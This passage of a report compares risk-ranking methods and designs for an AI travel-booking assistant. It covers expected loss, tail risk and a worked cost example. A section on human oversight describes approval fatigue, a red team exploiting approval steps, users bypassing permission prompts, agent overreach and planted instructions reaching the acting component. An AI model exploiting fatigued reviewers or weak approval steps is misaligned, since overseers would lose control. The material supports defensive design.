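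Vatanpour and colleagues tested a logarithmic matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can pass on, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer (the rank correlation was −0.81), so the conditions for Cox's worst result were present, but the matrix still correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. Its low category included infections with calculated risks from 0.003 to 3. The researchers found reversals only after adding hypothetical infections that fitted the trend in the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated a real virus with a risk of at least 3 low.

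They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to start a discussion but not to settle the decision. Wolters Kluwer argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical controls work.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the sum of each failure's yearly rate times its average cost, using the estimates themselves instead of scores. For the two failures, this is 0.02 × $1,000,000 + 50 × $100 = $25,000 a year. Pan and colleagues use a similar measure for AI agents, the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations.

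Expected loss is especially useful because it can be added across failures. The company can total the expected losses for a design, then add the cost of safeguards and staff time, because all of them are in dollars a year. This total is correct even when failures share a cause, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. A shared cause makes losses cluster in bad years, but it doesn't change the average over many years, provided that the rates include the failures it produces.

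The method needs real numbers, and the most important ones are often the least certain. The database leak accounts for $20,000 of the $25,000, but a company with ten years of records would have an 82% chance of never having seen one. Krisper recommends estimating a range for each quantity instead of a single value, then having a computer draw values from the ranges many times to produce a distribution of losses. A simpler check is to find the value at which the ranking would change. In this example, the wrong dates cost more than the database leak only if the leak happens less than once in 200 years.

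Expected loss also treats one loss of $1 million and 10,000 losses of $100 as equally bad. Wall therefore converts each outcome into a payoff that reflects the decision-maker's preferences, and chooses the option with the best average payoff. In his example of earthquake damage, two people have the same cost estimates, but the one whose reference point is a cost of 20 finds a significant risk, while the one whose reference point is 28 finds none.

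The payoff curve Wall uses comes from research on how people choose, and it flattens as losses grow. With his exponent of 0.7, a loss of $1 million counts as much as about 630 losses of $100, which would rank the wrong dates first again. A small company that could not survive the larger loss would want a curve that steepens as losses grow. People disagree about how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves, and a company that adds weight should state how much.

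### Measuring the bad years

Expected loss is the average loss per year, which may not match the loss in any actual year. The published database costs nothing in about 98% of years and $1 million in about 2%, while wrong dates cost close to $5,000 every year. Tail measures describe the losses in the bad years directly.

The simplest measure is the chance of losing more than a stated amount. The database has about a 2% chance each year of costing the company more than $500,000, and wrong dates have practically none. This measure is easy to explain, but the result depends on the threshold. If it were $1,000, losses from wrong dates would exceed it almost every year, and wrong dates would look far worse. The threshold should therefore correspond to something real, such as the loss at which the company would run out of cash. The measure also does not account for how far a loss exceeds the threshold,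 so a loss of $600,000 counts the same as one of $60 million.

Value at risk is an alternative that fixes the share of years, such as 5%, and measures the loss that the company exceeds in only that share. It is zero for the database, because 98% of years pass without a loss, and about $6,200 for wrong dates. This measure therefore makes the database look harmless.

Conditional value at risk avoids this by averaging the losses over the whole of the worst 5% of years. For the database, two-fifths of those years cost $1 million and the rest cost nothing:

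(0.02 × $1,000,000 + 0.03 × $0) / 0.05 = $400,000

For wrong dates the average is about $6,500, if the errors occur independently.

Tail measures can't be added across failures the way expected losses can, because the total depends on whether the failures happen in the same year. Suppose a design has two failures that each cost $1 million in 2% of years. The expected loss is $40,000 a year whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, the average loss in the worst 2% of years is about $1.02 million. If one stolen password causes both, that average is $2 million. A company that compares designs by their tails therefore has to estimate how often failures share a cause as well as how often each one happens, and few will have records long enough to check the result.

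### Limits first, ranking second

Most companies would not accept a serious chance of ruin to lower their average cost slightly. They can set a limit on the losses they will risk, discard every design that exceeds it, and rank the rest by total cost, including running costs and expected loss.

Suppose the travel company will accept at most a 1% chance a year of losing more than $500,000. The design with the two failures has a 2% chance and costs $25,000 a year. A version with stricter access to the database has a 0.5% chance and costs $30,000 a year: $5,000 for the database failure, $5,000 for wrong dates and $20,000 for the stricter access. Ranking by cost alone would favour the original design, but the limit rules it out. The limit therefore costs the company $5,000 a year, and the company can decide whether to pay that.

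The company should set the limit before it sees the results, or somebody may adjust it to save a favourite design. It should also apply the limit to the design as a whole, because if each failure only had to stay below 1%, an analyst could make the original design pass by splitting its database failure into two entries. A single limit can be too simple. Krisper describes a fuller version that states how large a loss is tolerable at each of several probabilities, which the company then compares with the design's curve of losses.

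A firm limit also rejects a design with a 1.1% chance and passes one with a 0.9% chance, although no available evidence could distinguish them. A cautious company checks the upper end of its estimate against the limit and collects more evidence if a design only just passes. If no design passes, it has to add safeguards, give the assistant less to do or admit that it is willing to accept more risk than it had thought. A risk matrix can't show whether a design meets such a limit, and the UK Ministry of Defence advises against using one to decide whether a system meets a numerical target.

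### Dominance

The company can reject a design without putting a price on anything if another design dominates it, meaning the other design is at least as good on every count and better on at least one.

| Design | Expected loss a year | Chance of losing over $500,000 a year | Running cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | 2% | $30,000 |
| B | $45,000 | 1% | $30,000 |
| C | $25,000 | 3% | $40,000 |

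Design B dominates design A, so the company can rule out A regardless of its view of catastrophes. Neither B nor C dominates the other. C costs $10,000 less in total but is three times as likely to produce a very large loss, so the company can choose between them only by deciding how much that added risk matters.

Dominance needs only an order on each criterion, so it works even with labels such as "minor" and "severe". But it often can't rank two designs. If the criteria were unrelated and had no ties, one of two designs would dominate the other 25% of the time with three criteria and about 3% of the time with six. Anyone who wants to keep a poor design from being ruled out can add criteria until it wins on one of them. Small differences can also mislead, so the company should treat two estimates as equal when there isn't enough evidence to tell them apart.

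*Criticality Assessment Methods*, from the engineering software company PTC, describes a similar procedure for failures within one FMEA. Failures that no other failure outranks on both severity and probability get rank 1. The analyst then sets them aside and repeats the process for rank 2. The published database and the wrong date would both get rank 1, since the published database is more severe and the wrong date is more frequent. A wrong room type that was both milder and rarer than a wrong date would get rank 2. The procedure can rank trivial failures too high, because the most frequent failure always gets rank 1, however little harm it does.

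### Why the top line doesn't choose the design

Most of these rules can rank the failures within one design, but comparing designs by their worst failures can be misleading. Suppose one design has failures that cost $30,000, $5,000 and $5,000 a year, while another has five that cost $14,000 each. The first design has the worst single failure, but its failures total $40,000 a year compared with $70,000 for the second, so it is much the better choice if expected loss is what matters. Dividing the list of failures more finely can also shrink the worst entry without changing the total.

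Scores and colours can't be added up to get the total, because nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard that lists this among the limitations of risk matrices.

A ranked list of risks doesn't show which repair to make first either, because it leaves out what each repair achieves and costs. The published database is the larger of the two risks. Suppose its only available safeguard would cut the expected loss from $20,000 to $10,000 a year and cost $15,000 a year, while text messages to customers would cut the loss from wrong dates from $5,000 to $2,000 and cost $1,000. On average, the database safeguard would cost $5,000 a year more than it saved, while the text messages would save $2,000 more than they cost. The company should therefore start with the text messages, unless the database breaches a limit.

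| Rule | Data needed | What it hides | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk priority number | Three scores for each failure | How much worse one level is than another | Starting a discussion of repairs within one design |
| Action Priority | Three scores and the handbook's table | The order within each group, and severe failures with good detection scores | Deciding which failures in one design need a documented response |
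| Coloured risk matrix | A severity and a likelihood category for each failure | Differences within a cell, and the total | Early screening |
| Logarithmic matrix with added levels | Estimates to the nearest factor of ten | Differences too small to show after rounding | Screening with rough numbers |
| Expected loss | A rate and an average cost for each failure | How the losses fall between good and bad years | Comparing designs whose worst losses are affordable |
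| Chance of exceeding a stated loss | The distribution of yearly losses | How far losses go beyond the stated amount | Setting and checking a limit |
| Conditional value at risk | The distribution of yearly losses, including common causes | Costs in ordinary years | Comparing designs with rare, very large losses |
| Limits first, ranking second | A limit, and estimates good enough to check it | How narrowly a design passed or failed | Choosing a design when some losses are unacceptable |
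| Dominance | An order on each count | How large the differences are | Removing clearly worse designs before weighing the rest |

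## Weighing one critical scenario against many small failures

Suppose the travel company's managers are about to choose the orchestrator design when one of them asks what would happen if somebody used the assistant to steal every payment card the company has on file. They can all picture the headlines, so they switch to the privilege-separated design without estimating how likely the theft is under either design. The choice may be right, but they haven't shown that it is.

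The theft may be so unlikely that preventing it is worth less than the everyday reliability the company would give up. It may also be equally likely under every design. If the easiest way to steal the cards is with an administrator's password, a thief could do that under any of the four designs. The company should then protect the password, but the risk of theft is no reason to prefer one design to another.

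### Why people overlook the probability

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it is and give little thought to how likely it is. He describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a $20 penalty or of a short, painful electric shock.

| Outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
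|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the penalty when it was almost certain, but only about 40% more to avoid the shock.

Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker evidence about emotion. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, students facing a risk of 1 in 100,000 offered 2.7 times as much on average as those facing 1 in 1,000,000. With a gruesome description, they offered 1.8 times as much. The difference between these ratios was not statistically significant, and even with the plain description, the ratio was far below the tenfold difference in risk.

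Sunstein also cites research suggesting that people handle small probabilities badly even without strong emotions. In one study, people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. In another, people making imaginary management decisions rarely asked for probabilities. Discussing an unlikely danger can also increase concern about it, even if most of the discussion is reassuring. The managers therefore need to use the probability of the card theft in a calculation, not just write it down.

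Dread can still be evidence of severity. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who made the case for studying public judgements of risk in *Perception of risk* (1987), thinks they reflect more than a failure to understand statistics. People also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether they can control it and who bears it. Sunstein accepts that such concerns can be reasonable, but he thinks neglect of probability explains much of the disagreement between the public and experts. The company can allow for both views by including these concerns in its severity rating and still estimating how likely the failure is. For example, if the managers think the theft is worse than its financial cost because customers never agreed to the risk, they can raise its severity rating.

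### The break-even test

The company can find out how much safer a design must be to justify its extra everyday failures. Suppose the safer design adds C dollars a year in small failures and reduces the yearly probability of the critical event by Δp. If the event costs L dollars, the design saves Δp × L a year on average. It is worth choosing on expected loss if

Δp × L > C, or Δp > C / L

Suppose the card theft would cost $10 million, and the privilege-separated design leaves 500 more valid requests undone each year, at a cost of $100 each. The extra failures cost $50,000 a year, or 0.5% of the cost of the theft. The design therefore reduces expected losses only if it cuts the yearly probability of the theft by more than 0.5 percentage points, which means preventing more than one theft every 200 years on average.

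If the probability of the theft is 0.8% a year with the orchestrator and 0.2% with the privilege-separated design, the 0.6-point reduction saves $60,000 a year on average, $10,000 more than it costs. But if the probability is only 0.3% with the orchestrator, the privilege-separated design fails the test even if it makes the theft impossible, because it can save at most $30,000 a year. Knowing that one design is "ten times safer" is therefore not enough to choose it, since a tenfold reduction passes the test from 0.8% but not from 0.3%.

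The calculation should include any difference in running costs. If the event is equally likely under every design, Δp is zero and the event can't justify any extra cost, however large the loss. A company that could barely survive the event may want to count the loss as, say, three times its financial cost, which would lower the required reduction to about 0.17 points.

To apply the test, the company only has to judge whether the reduction is above or below half a point, not estimate the exact probability. Suppose three equally credible experts estimate the reduction at 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 points. The average is 0.6, so the privilege-separated design passes, although two of the three estimates are too low for it to pass. The average is the right figure for calculating expected loss, but here it depends heavily on one expert. The company should find out what that expert knows before it spends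 $50,000 a year based on the estimate.

### When an average hides a disaster

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a small risk as zero. In insurance experiments that Sunstein describes, people paid little or nothing to cover a risk below some probability threshold, but far more than the expected loss to cover one above it. Ignoring tiny risks may be sensible for one person, but it is less sensible for someone responsible for many people, because a risk of 1 in 500,000 means about 400 victims if 200 million people face it. Likewise, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 emails might never happen to one clerk, but the travel company's assistant would produce it about once a year.

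An overall score can hide such a failure even when everyone takes probabilities seriously. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%, which an average could obscure.

Suppose they had included safety as a fourth equal part. An agent that scored 0.80 on the other three and never broke a rule would average 0.85. A second agent that scored 0.83 on those three and caused catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks would score 0.99 on safety under their formula and average 0.87. The second agent would rank higher despite causing 1,000 catastrophes a year across the travel company's 100,000 emails.

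Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, so better performance elsewhere can't make up for it. This prevents the mistake in the example, but their safety score is an average, so milder violations can still mask a rare disaster. A ban on any deterioration is also too strict for small tests. In one pass through the study's 26 airline tasks, a single extra violation would lower compliance by nearly four percentage points, and that violation might be due to chance.

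### The case for a limit

Some losses are large enough to bankrupt the travel company. A 1% yearly chance of such a loss adds up to an 18% chance over 20 years. An expected loss averages over many years or many companies, but if this company goes bankrupt in its third year, it gets none of the savings from later years.

Another objection to weighing applies when a failure could irreversibly harm other people. The company keeps the money it saves with a cheaper design, but the stolen records belong to customers who never agreed to the risk, and some of them may suffer harm that money cannot repair. It's hard to see why the company's savings should count against that harm at all, even if they exceed the expected losses.

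The estimates may also be too poor to base a tradeoff on. If the yearly probability of the theft could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, its expected loss ranges from $1,000 to $100,000. Someone who wants the cheaper design can choose a figure near the bottom of the range without saying anything false. A limit set in advance is harder to dismiss. Sunstein himself allows that when people can't assign probabilities, they may do well to focus on the worst case.

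### The case for weighing

A limit of zero rejects every design, because any assistant that can change a booking can change the wrong one. The clerks it would replace can also lose a customer list, so rejecting every design means accepting the clerks' risks. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, point out that overreacting to a danger can increase risk, as when people drive because they are afraid to fly.

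If the company pays $50,000 a year to cut the probability of the theft by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents an average loss of only $10,000. Spending the same money on reducing wrong dates and missed requests might prevent several times as much harm.

Small failures also affect people who didn't choose the design or agree to its failures. Each year 500 customers' requests go unanswered, and some of these customers may miss a wedding or a last visit to a relative, which can't be replaced the way a stolen bank card can. Each failure costs the company $100, but that figure leaves out much of what matters to the customers, so it isn't enough to show that the failures are minor.

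### A limit that both sides can accept

Supporters of a limit have to concede that it can't be zero. Once they set it at, say, 0.1% a year, they need the same kind of probability estimates they distrusted. They should also work out what the limit costs. If the company has to pay $50,000 a year to reduce the probability of the theft by 0.1 percentage points, it is paying at a rate of $50 million per theft prevented.

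Supporters of weighing a critical failure against many small ones have to concede that an average is a poor guide for a company that can't survive the critical one. They also have to concede that customers may have a claim to protection that the company's savings don't outweigh, and that a calculation is no better than its estimates.

A limit with a stated probability can satisfy both sides. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is extremely strict but not zero. Such a limit works for the travel company if at least one affordable design meets it, the evidence can show which designs do, and the people at risk could reasonably accept the remaining risk. The company can then apply the limit before weighing everything else.

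If the evidence can't distinguish a 0.05% chance from a 0.5% chance, it is more useful to limit the size of the loss, which doesn't require an estimate of how often attackers succeed. The company could leave the card numbers with its payment provider and let the assistant use a code that works only for existing bookings. It could also restrict the number of records the assistant can open in an hour. Engineers would still have to check that attackers can't get around these limits.

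### How small failures lead to large ones

Small failures can make the critical event more likely by tiring the people who are supposed to prevent it. The break-even test leaves this out because it treats the two as separate. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their work before it takes effect. This protection depends on careful review, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

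Reviewer fatigue is only one reason human approval fails. Microsoft's red team reported in June 2026 that it had exploited human approval more consistently than any other weak point. It sometimes wore reviewers down with repeated requests, but it also exploited systems that didn't always ask for approval and used harmful plans in which no single step seemed to need it. Several attacks achieved serious results without any human involvement after the agent had started.

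The most detailed approval rates come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of its proposed plans. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Users may also come to trust the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

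Anthropic tested attention more directly by replacing the text of one permission request, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain that decline, but most testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session.

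Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose, because they were working in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects. The exact rates may not apply to the travel company's staff, but the company shouldn't assume that a person will catch nearly every dangerous action.

Reducing the number of approval requests doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another wrote general rules in advance, such as "always ask before spending money", and saw about 11 requests instead of 18. The group with rules blocked 20 percentage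 points fewer of the excessive actions. Users in that group had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

In Yan's study, people who approved each action also did slightly better than an automatic reviewer, the opposite of Anthropic's result. They had only 18 actions to review, so they had little time to get tired. Excessive actions also made up a much larger share of what they saw than dangerous commands did in Anthropic's experiment.

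The wording of an agent's request for approval also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the action would do (some reports involved both). These reports give no failure rate, but they suggest that a request should describe the consequences of an action as well as the command.

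### False alarms and workarounds

The travel company's scan of outgoing mail could cause the same fatigue. It holds back 500 harmless replies a year and about four that disclose customers' records, so only about one alert in 130 is a real disclosure. If staff spot only half of the real disclosures, the expected loss from disclosures is $10,500 a year instead of the $1,000 the engineers calculated for the scan.

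People may also switch off a safeguard that interrupts them too often. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests bypassed. That figure doesn't show why users bypass them, but the company should at least check how often its staff turn off the mail scan.

Staff may turn to other tools if an assistant fails too often. If it keeps rejecting valid requests, an employee might paste customers' emails into a personal chatbot, outside the company's safeguards. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who built his own approval system because colleagues hated constant approval requests, but that is one story from a company promoting its product.

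These effects can change the result of the break-even test. Suppose the privilege-separated design reduces the probability of the card theft by 0.6 percentage points only if staff check every action it passes to them. If tired staff make the reduction a third smaller, or 0.4 points, it no longer justifies $50,000 a year in extra failures.

### Keeping approvals meaningful

If staff had to approve all 100,000 emails, they would make about 400 decisions every working day. If the assistant asked only about large charges and cancellations that can't be reversed, it might need 2,000 approvals a year, or eight a day. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking clearly dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. Sorting the actions correctly is difficult, and any action the system wrongly treats as low-risk gets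 no review.

Microsoft also advises developers to split combined actions before asking for approval. It recommends basing each action's description on the tool calls rather than the agent's own account, because a manipulated agent might describe a harmful action as routine.

The company then has to measure whether reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests recording how long they take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals and blocking them before they can take effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time. A falling rejection rate could mean the agent has improved, so the planted proposals provide better evidence.

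The company should not let the agent ask for approval less often just because people have repeatedly approved its requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approvals sometimes seemed to reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. A system that learned from those approvals could give the agent more freedom just when its reviewers had stopped checking.

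### How to tell which mistake a ranking has made

| What a reviewer finds | Likely mistake | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario that decided the choice has no probability | Worst case dominates | Run the break-even test |
| Making the event ten times less likely changes nobody's mind | Worst case dominates | Ask whether the managers want a limit, and what they would pay for it |
| The event is equally likely under every design | Worst case dominates | Remove it from the comparison and deal with it separately |
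| Small failures appear only as "minor", without counts | Worst case dominates | Estimate their number and total cost |
| A single score has no figure for the largest losses beside it | Average hides a disaster | Ask for the distribution of losses |
| A severe failure has a likelihood of zero because tests never produced it | Average hides a disaster | Enter the upper bound and see whether the ranking changes |
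| A score improved while severe failures became more common | Average hides a disaster | Compare the severe failures separately |
| The estimate assumes that human approval stops every bad action | Average hides a disaster | Test reviewers with planted proposals |

A reviewer can also rank the designs with and without the critical event. If the order stays the same, the managers don't need to agree on the event's probability to choose a design. If the order changes, they should put most of their remaining effort into estimating how much each design changes that probability.

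## A worked comparison of three designs, and how to test the result

The travel company must now choose between the single agent, the privilege-separated design and the orchestrator. Each would handle 100,000 emails a year, with the same model, the same attackers and the same running costs apart from safeguards. All figures in this example are invented and replace those in earlier examples.

### From counts to yearly losses

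The engineers have grouped the failures on their list into three types that don't overlap. Minor errors, which cover small slips in a reply and valid requests that a clerk has to finish, cost $5 each, mostly in staff time. A wrong booking change costs $500. A data disclosure costs $2 million, because it would expose most of the customer database.

| Failure | Cost each time | Single agent | Privilege-separated | Orchestrator |
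|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor error | $5 | 4,000 a year | 8,000 a year | 3,000 a year |
| Wrong booking change | $500 | 100 a year | 100 a year | 200 a year |
| Data disclosure | $2 million | 0.1 a year | 0.005 a year | 0.15 a year |

A rate of 0.1 a year means one disclosure in ten years on average, and 0.005 means one in 200 years. The privilege-separated design makes minor errors most often because its short form has no field for unusual requests. The orchestrator catches more small slips than the others, but its handoffs lead to more wrong changes.

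The expected loss for the single agent is

4,000 × $5 + 100 × $500 + 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $270,000 a year

The same calculation gives $100,000 for the privilege-separated design and $415,000 for the orchestrator.

| Expected loss a year | Single agent | Privilege-separated | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | $20,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Wrong booking changes | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
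| Data disclosures | $200,000 | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $270,000 | $100,000 | $415,000 |

Disclosures account for almost three-quarters of the loss with the single agent and the orchestrator, so the company looks for safeguards against disclosures first.

### Adding the safeguards

For $30,000 a year, the company can narrow the single agent's database access and scan its outgoing mail, which would cut its disclosures by 90%. Similar protection for the orchestrator has to cover more agents. It would cost $50,000 a year and cut disclosures by 80%. The engineers buy no extra protection for the privilege-separated design, because its disclosures cost only $10,000 a year on average and even a perfect safeguard would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile.

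| With safeguards | Single agent | Privilege-separated | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors and wrong changes | $70,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| Data disclosures | $20,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of safeguards | $30,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total a year | $120,000 | $100,000 | $225,000 |
| Chance of a disclosure in a year, before safeguards | 9.5% | 0.5% | 13.9% |
| Chance of a disclosure in a year, after safeguards | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

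The last two rows give the chance of at least one disclosure. If disclosures happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, that chance is

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λ)

It is slightly lower than λ, because an unlucky year can contain more than one disclosure.

The safeguard cuts the single agent's total by $150,000 a year, but the company's accounts will rarely show this saving. In about nine years out of ten there is no disclosure, and the unprotected single agent costs $70,000, less than any other option. A manager who looks only at last year's costs could reasonably think that the safeguard wastes $30,000.

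### How far each estimate can move

The privilege-separated design beats the safeguarded single agent by $20,000 a year, which is not much given how rough the estimates are. The engineers therefore calculate how far each estimate would have to move before the two designs tied. If a minor error costs c dollars, the yearly totals are

single agent with safeguard: $100,000 + 4,000c

privilege-separated design: $60,000 + 8,000c

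Both totals are $140,000 when c is $10. Above $10, the safeguarded single agent is cheaper because it makes half as many minor errors. At $40 an hour, $5 pays for seven and a half minutes of a clerk's time and $10 pays for fifteen, so the choice could depend on how long a clerk takes to fix a minor error. The orchestrator makes the fewest minor errors, but it would be the cheapest design only if each one cost more than $110.

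| Estimate | Figure used | Figure at which the single agent ties with the privilege-separated design |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a minor error | $5 | $10 |
| Minor errors, privilege-separated | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Wrong changes, privilege-separated | 100 | 140 |
| Wrong changes, single agent | 100 | 60 |
| Disclosures, privilege-separated | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Cost of the single agent's safeguard | $30,000 | $10,000 |
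| Cost of a disclosure | $2 million | About $210,000 |

The last row assumes that the company would drop the single agent's safeguard, since a disclosure that cheap wouldn't justify it. The table leaves out the cost of a wrong booking change because both of these designs make 100 wrong changes a year. That cost, whatever it is, adds the same amount to each total and can't affect the choice between them.

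Each row changes only one estimate, but several can be wrong at once. If a minor error costs $8 and the privilege-separated design makes 120 wrong changes, the safeguarded single agent is cheaper by $2,000, although neither revised estimate alone would make it cheaper.

### Disclosure rates ten times higher or lower

The disclosure rates are the weakest estimates, and they could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

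| Disclosure rate | Single agent with safeguard | Single agent without safeguard | Privilege-separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | $102,000 | $90,000 | $91,000 |
| As estimated | $120,000 | $270,000 | $100,000 |
| Ten times higher | $300,000 | $2,070,000 | $190,000 |

Some errors would affect both designs. For example, if the engineers have underestimated the number of hostile emails, both rates are too low. If both rates are ten times higher, the privilege-separated design is ahead by $110,000. If both are ten times lower, it practically ties with a single agent that has no safeguard.

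Other errors affect only one design. For example, the engineers may have missed a way, such as the notes field in a hotel record, for untrusted text to reach the part that changes bookings. If that makes the privilege-separated design's rate ten times higher and leaves the single agent's unchanged, the safeguarded single agent is cheaper by $70,000. If only the single agent's rate is ten times higher, the privilege-separated design is cheaper by $200,000.

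If only the single agent's rate is ten times lower, it costs $102,000 with the safeguard and narrowly loses. But at that rate the safeguard prevents only $18,000 of losses a year for $30,000, so the company wouldn't buy it. Without the safeguard, the single agent costs $90,000 and wins. Analysts should therefore reconsider the safeguards whenever they change an estimate.

### Ranking by the worst case or by the number of failures

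All three designs can disclose the database, which would cost $2 million in each case. Ranking them by worst case alone therefore produces a three-way tie, even though the orchestrator is 30 times as likely as the privilege-separated design to cause a disclosure before safeguards are applied, and about six times as likely afterward.

Ranking the designs by number of failures puts the orchestrator first with about 3,200 a year, the single agent second with 4,100 and the privilege-separated design last with 8,100, which is the reverse of their order by total cost. More than nine in ten failures in every design are minor errors, so the ranking depends almost entirely on them. A company that tracks a single error rate can easily make the mistake of ranking this way, because the orchestrator's 3.2% would look clearly better than the privilege-separated design's 8.1%.

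### Which estimate to measure next

Measuring an estimate more precisely is worth paying for only if the result might change the choice. The most that a measurement can be worth is

value = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost if the company could learn the answer before choosing

Suppose the managers think there is an 80% chance that a minor error costs $3 and a 20% chance that it costs $13, for an average of $5. At $3, the privilege-separated design is still the better choice. At $13, that design costs $164,000 a year and the safeguarded single agent costs $152,000, so switching would save $12,000 a year. Learning the true cost of a minor error is therefore worth 20% of $12,000, or $2,400 a year, and $7,200 if the company keeps the design for three years. Reviewing 200 minor errors at ten minutes each would cost about $1,300. The sample should include requests that the short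 form can't handle, because these make up most of the extra errors in the privilege-separated design and may take clerks longer than ordinary slips.

The privilege-separated design's disclosure rate matters more but is harder to measure. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the separation works as designed and allows 0.001 disclosures a year, and a 10% chance that an overlooked path raises the rate to 0.041. The average is still 0.005. If the path exists, the design costs $172,000 a year, which is $52,000 more than the safeguarded single agent. Knowing for certain whether the path exists would therefore be worth $5,200 a year, or 10% of that difference.

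Ordinary testing could not provide that knowledge, because the two designs tie at 0.015 disclosures a year, or about one in 6.7 million emails. The company would need about 20 million test emails without a disclosure to show that the rate was lower. The engineers can instead look for the path itself by tracing every field that the acting component reads and planting instructions in each one. If the search costs $4,000 and has an even chance of finding a path that exists, it is worth about $7,800 over three years, or $3,800 after its cost. The review of minor errors is worth up to $5,900 after its cost, so the company should start there, though it can afford to do both.

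The company should also stop measuring once more precision can't change the choice. AISI's optstop tool for testing language models keeps running where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. The travel company can apply the same idea to its tie points. If the privilege-separated design makes 80 minor errors in 1,000 test emails, its true rate is probably between 6.3% and 9.7%. That range is below the tie point of 12%, so the company doesn't need to count any more minor errors for this design.

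Wrong booking changes are rarer and take much longer to measure. The company would need about 50,000 emails per design to distinguish 100 wrong changes a year from 140. It is probably better to choose a design and track wrong changes once it is in use.

### Reporting a near tie

The managers need to know how close the result is and what would reverse it. The engineers might write:

The privilege-separated design costs about $100,000 a year, the single agent with its safeguard about $120,000, and the orchestrator about $225,000. The single agent becomes cheaper than the privilege-separated design if a minor error costs more than $10, or if separation allows three times as many disclosures as we estimate.

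The orchestrator is not part of the near tie. Even if it never disclosed anything and needed no safeguard, it would cost $115,000 a year, which is more than the current estimate for the privilege-separated design.

When the totals are nearly tied, the company can weigh other factors. It already runs the single agent, and replacing it might cost $60,000, which would take three years to recover at $20,000 a year. The privilege-separated design has half the chance of a disclosure, and a company that could barely survive one might accept a few thousand dollars in extra costs for the lower risk. The company could also run the new design on a tenth of its mail before replacing the single agent entirely.

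A limit on disclosures may not settle the matter either. If the managers accept at most a 1% chance of a disclosure each year, the safeguarded single agent passes by about 0.005 percentage points. The engineers don't know the rate nearly that accurately, so the managers should treat the result as undecided.

### What makes the estimates expire

Pan and colleagues' rule that evidence covers only the configuration tested applies to every figure in the example. The company can calculate the effects of some changes in advance, such as an increase in volume. If every failure rises in proportion to the number of emails but the safeguard still costs $30,000, the privilege-separated design and the safeguarded single agent cost the same at 300,000 emails a year. Above that, the single agent is cheaper because it spreads the cost of the safeguard over more emails. This calculation assumes that hostile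 mail grows at the same rate as ordinary mail, which it may not.

A new permission can undo a design's main advantage. Suppose clerks get tired of handling unusual requests, so a programmer adds a free-text field to the form. Minor errors fall from 8,000 to 5,000 a year, which saves $15,000. But the field can now carry planted instructions, and the saving disappears if the disclosure rate rises from once in 200 years to once in 80. The company would see the saving in the first month but might not notice the added risk for decades.

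A new tool can add failures that aren't on the list, so the engineers have to redraw the data flows before they redo any estimates. Attack trees help them see which estimates to revisit. Van hamme and colleagues point out that when a new attack technique appears, the tree shows which attack objectives and harms it affects.

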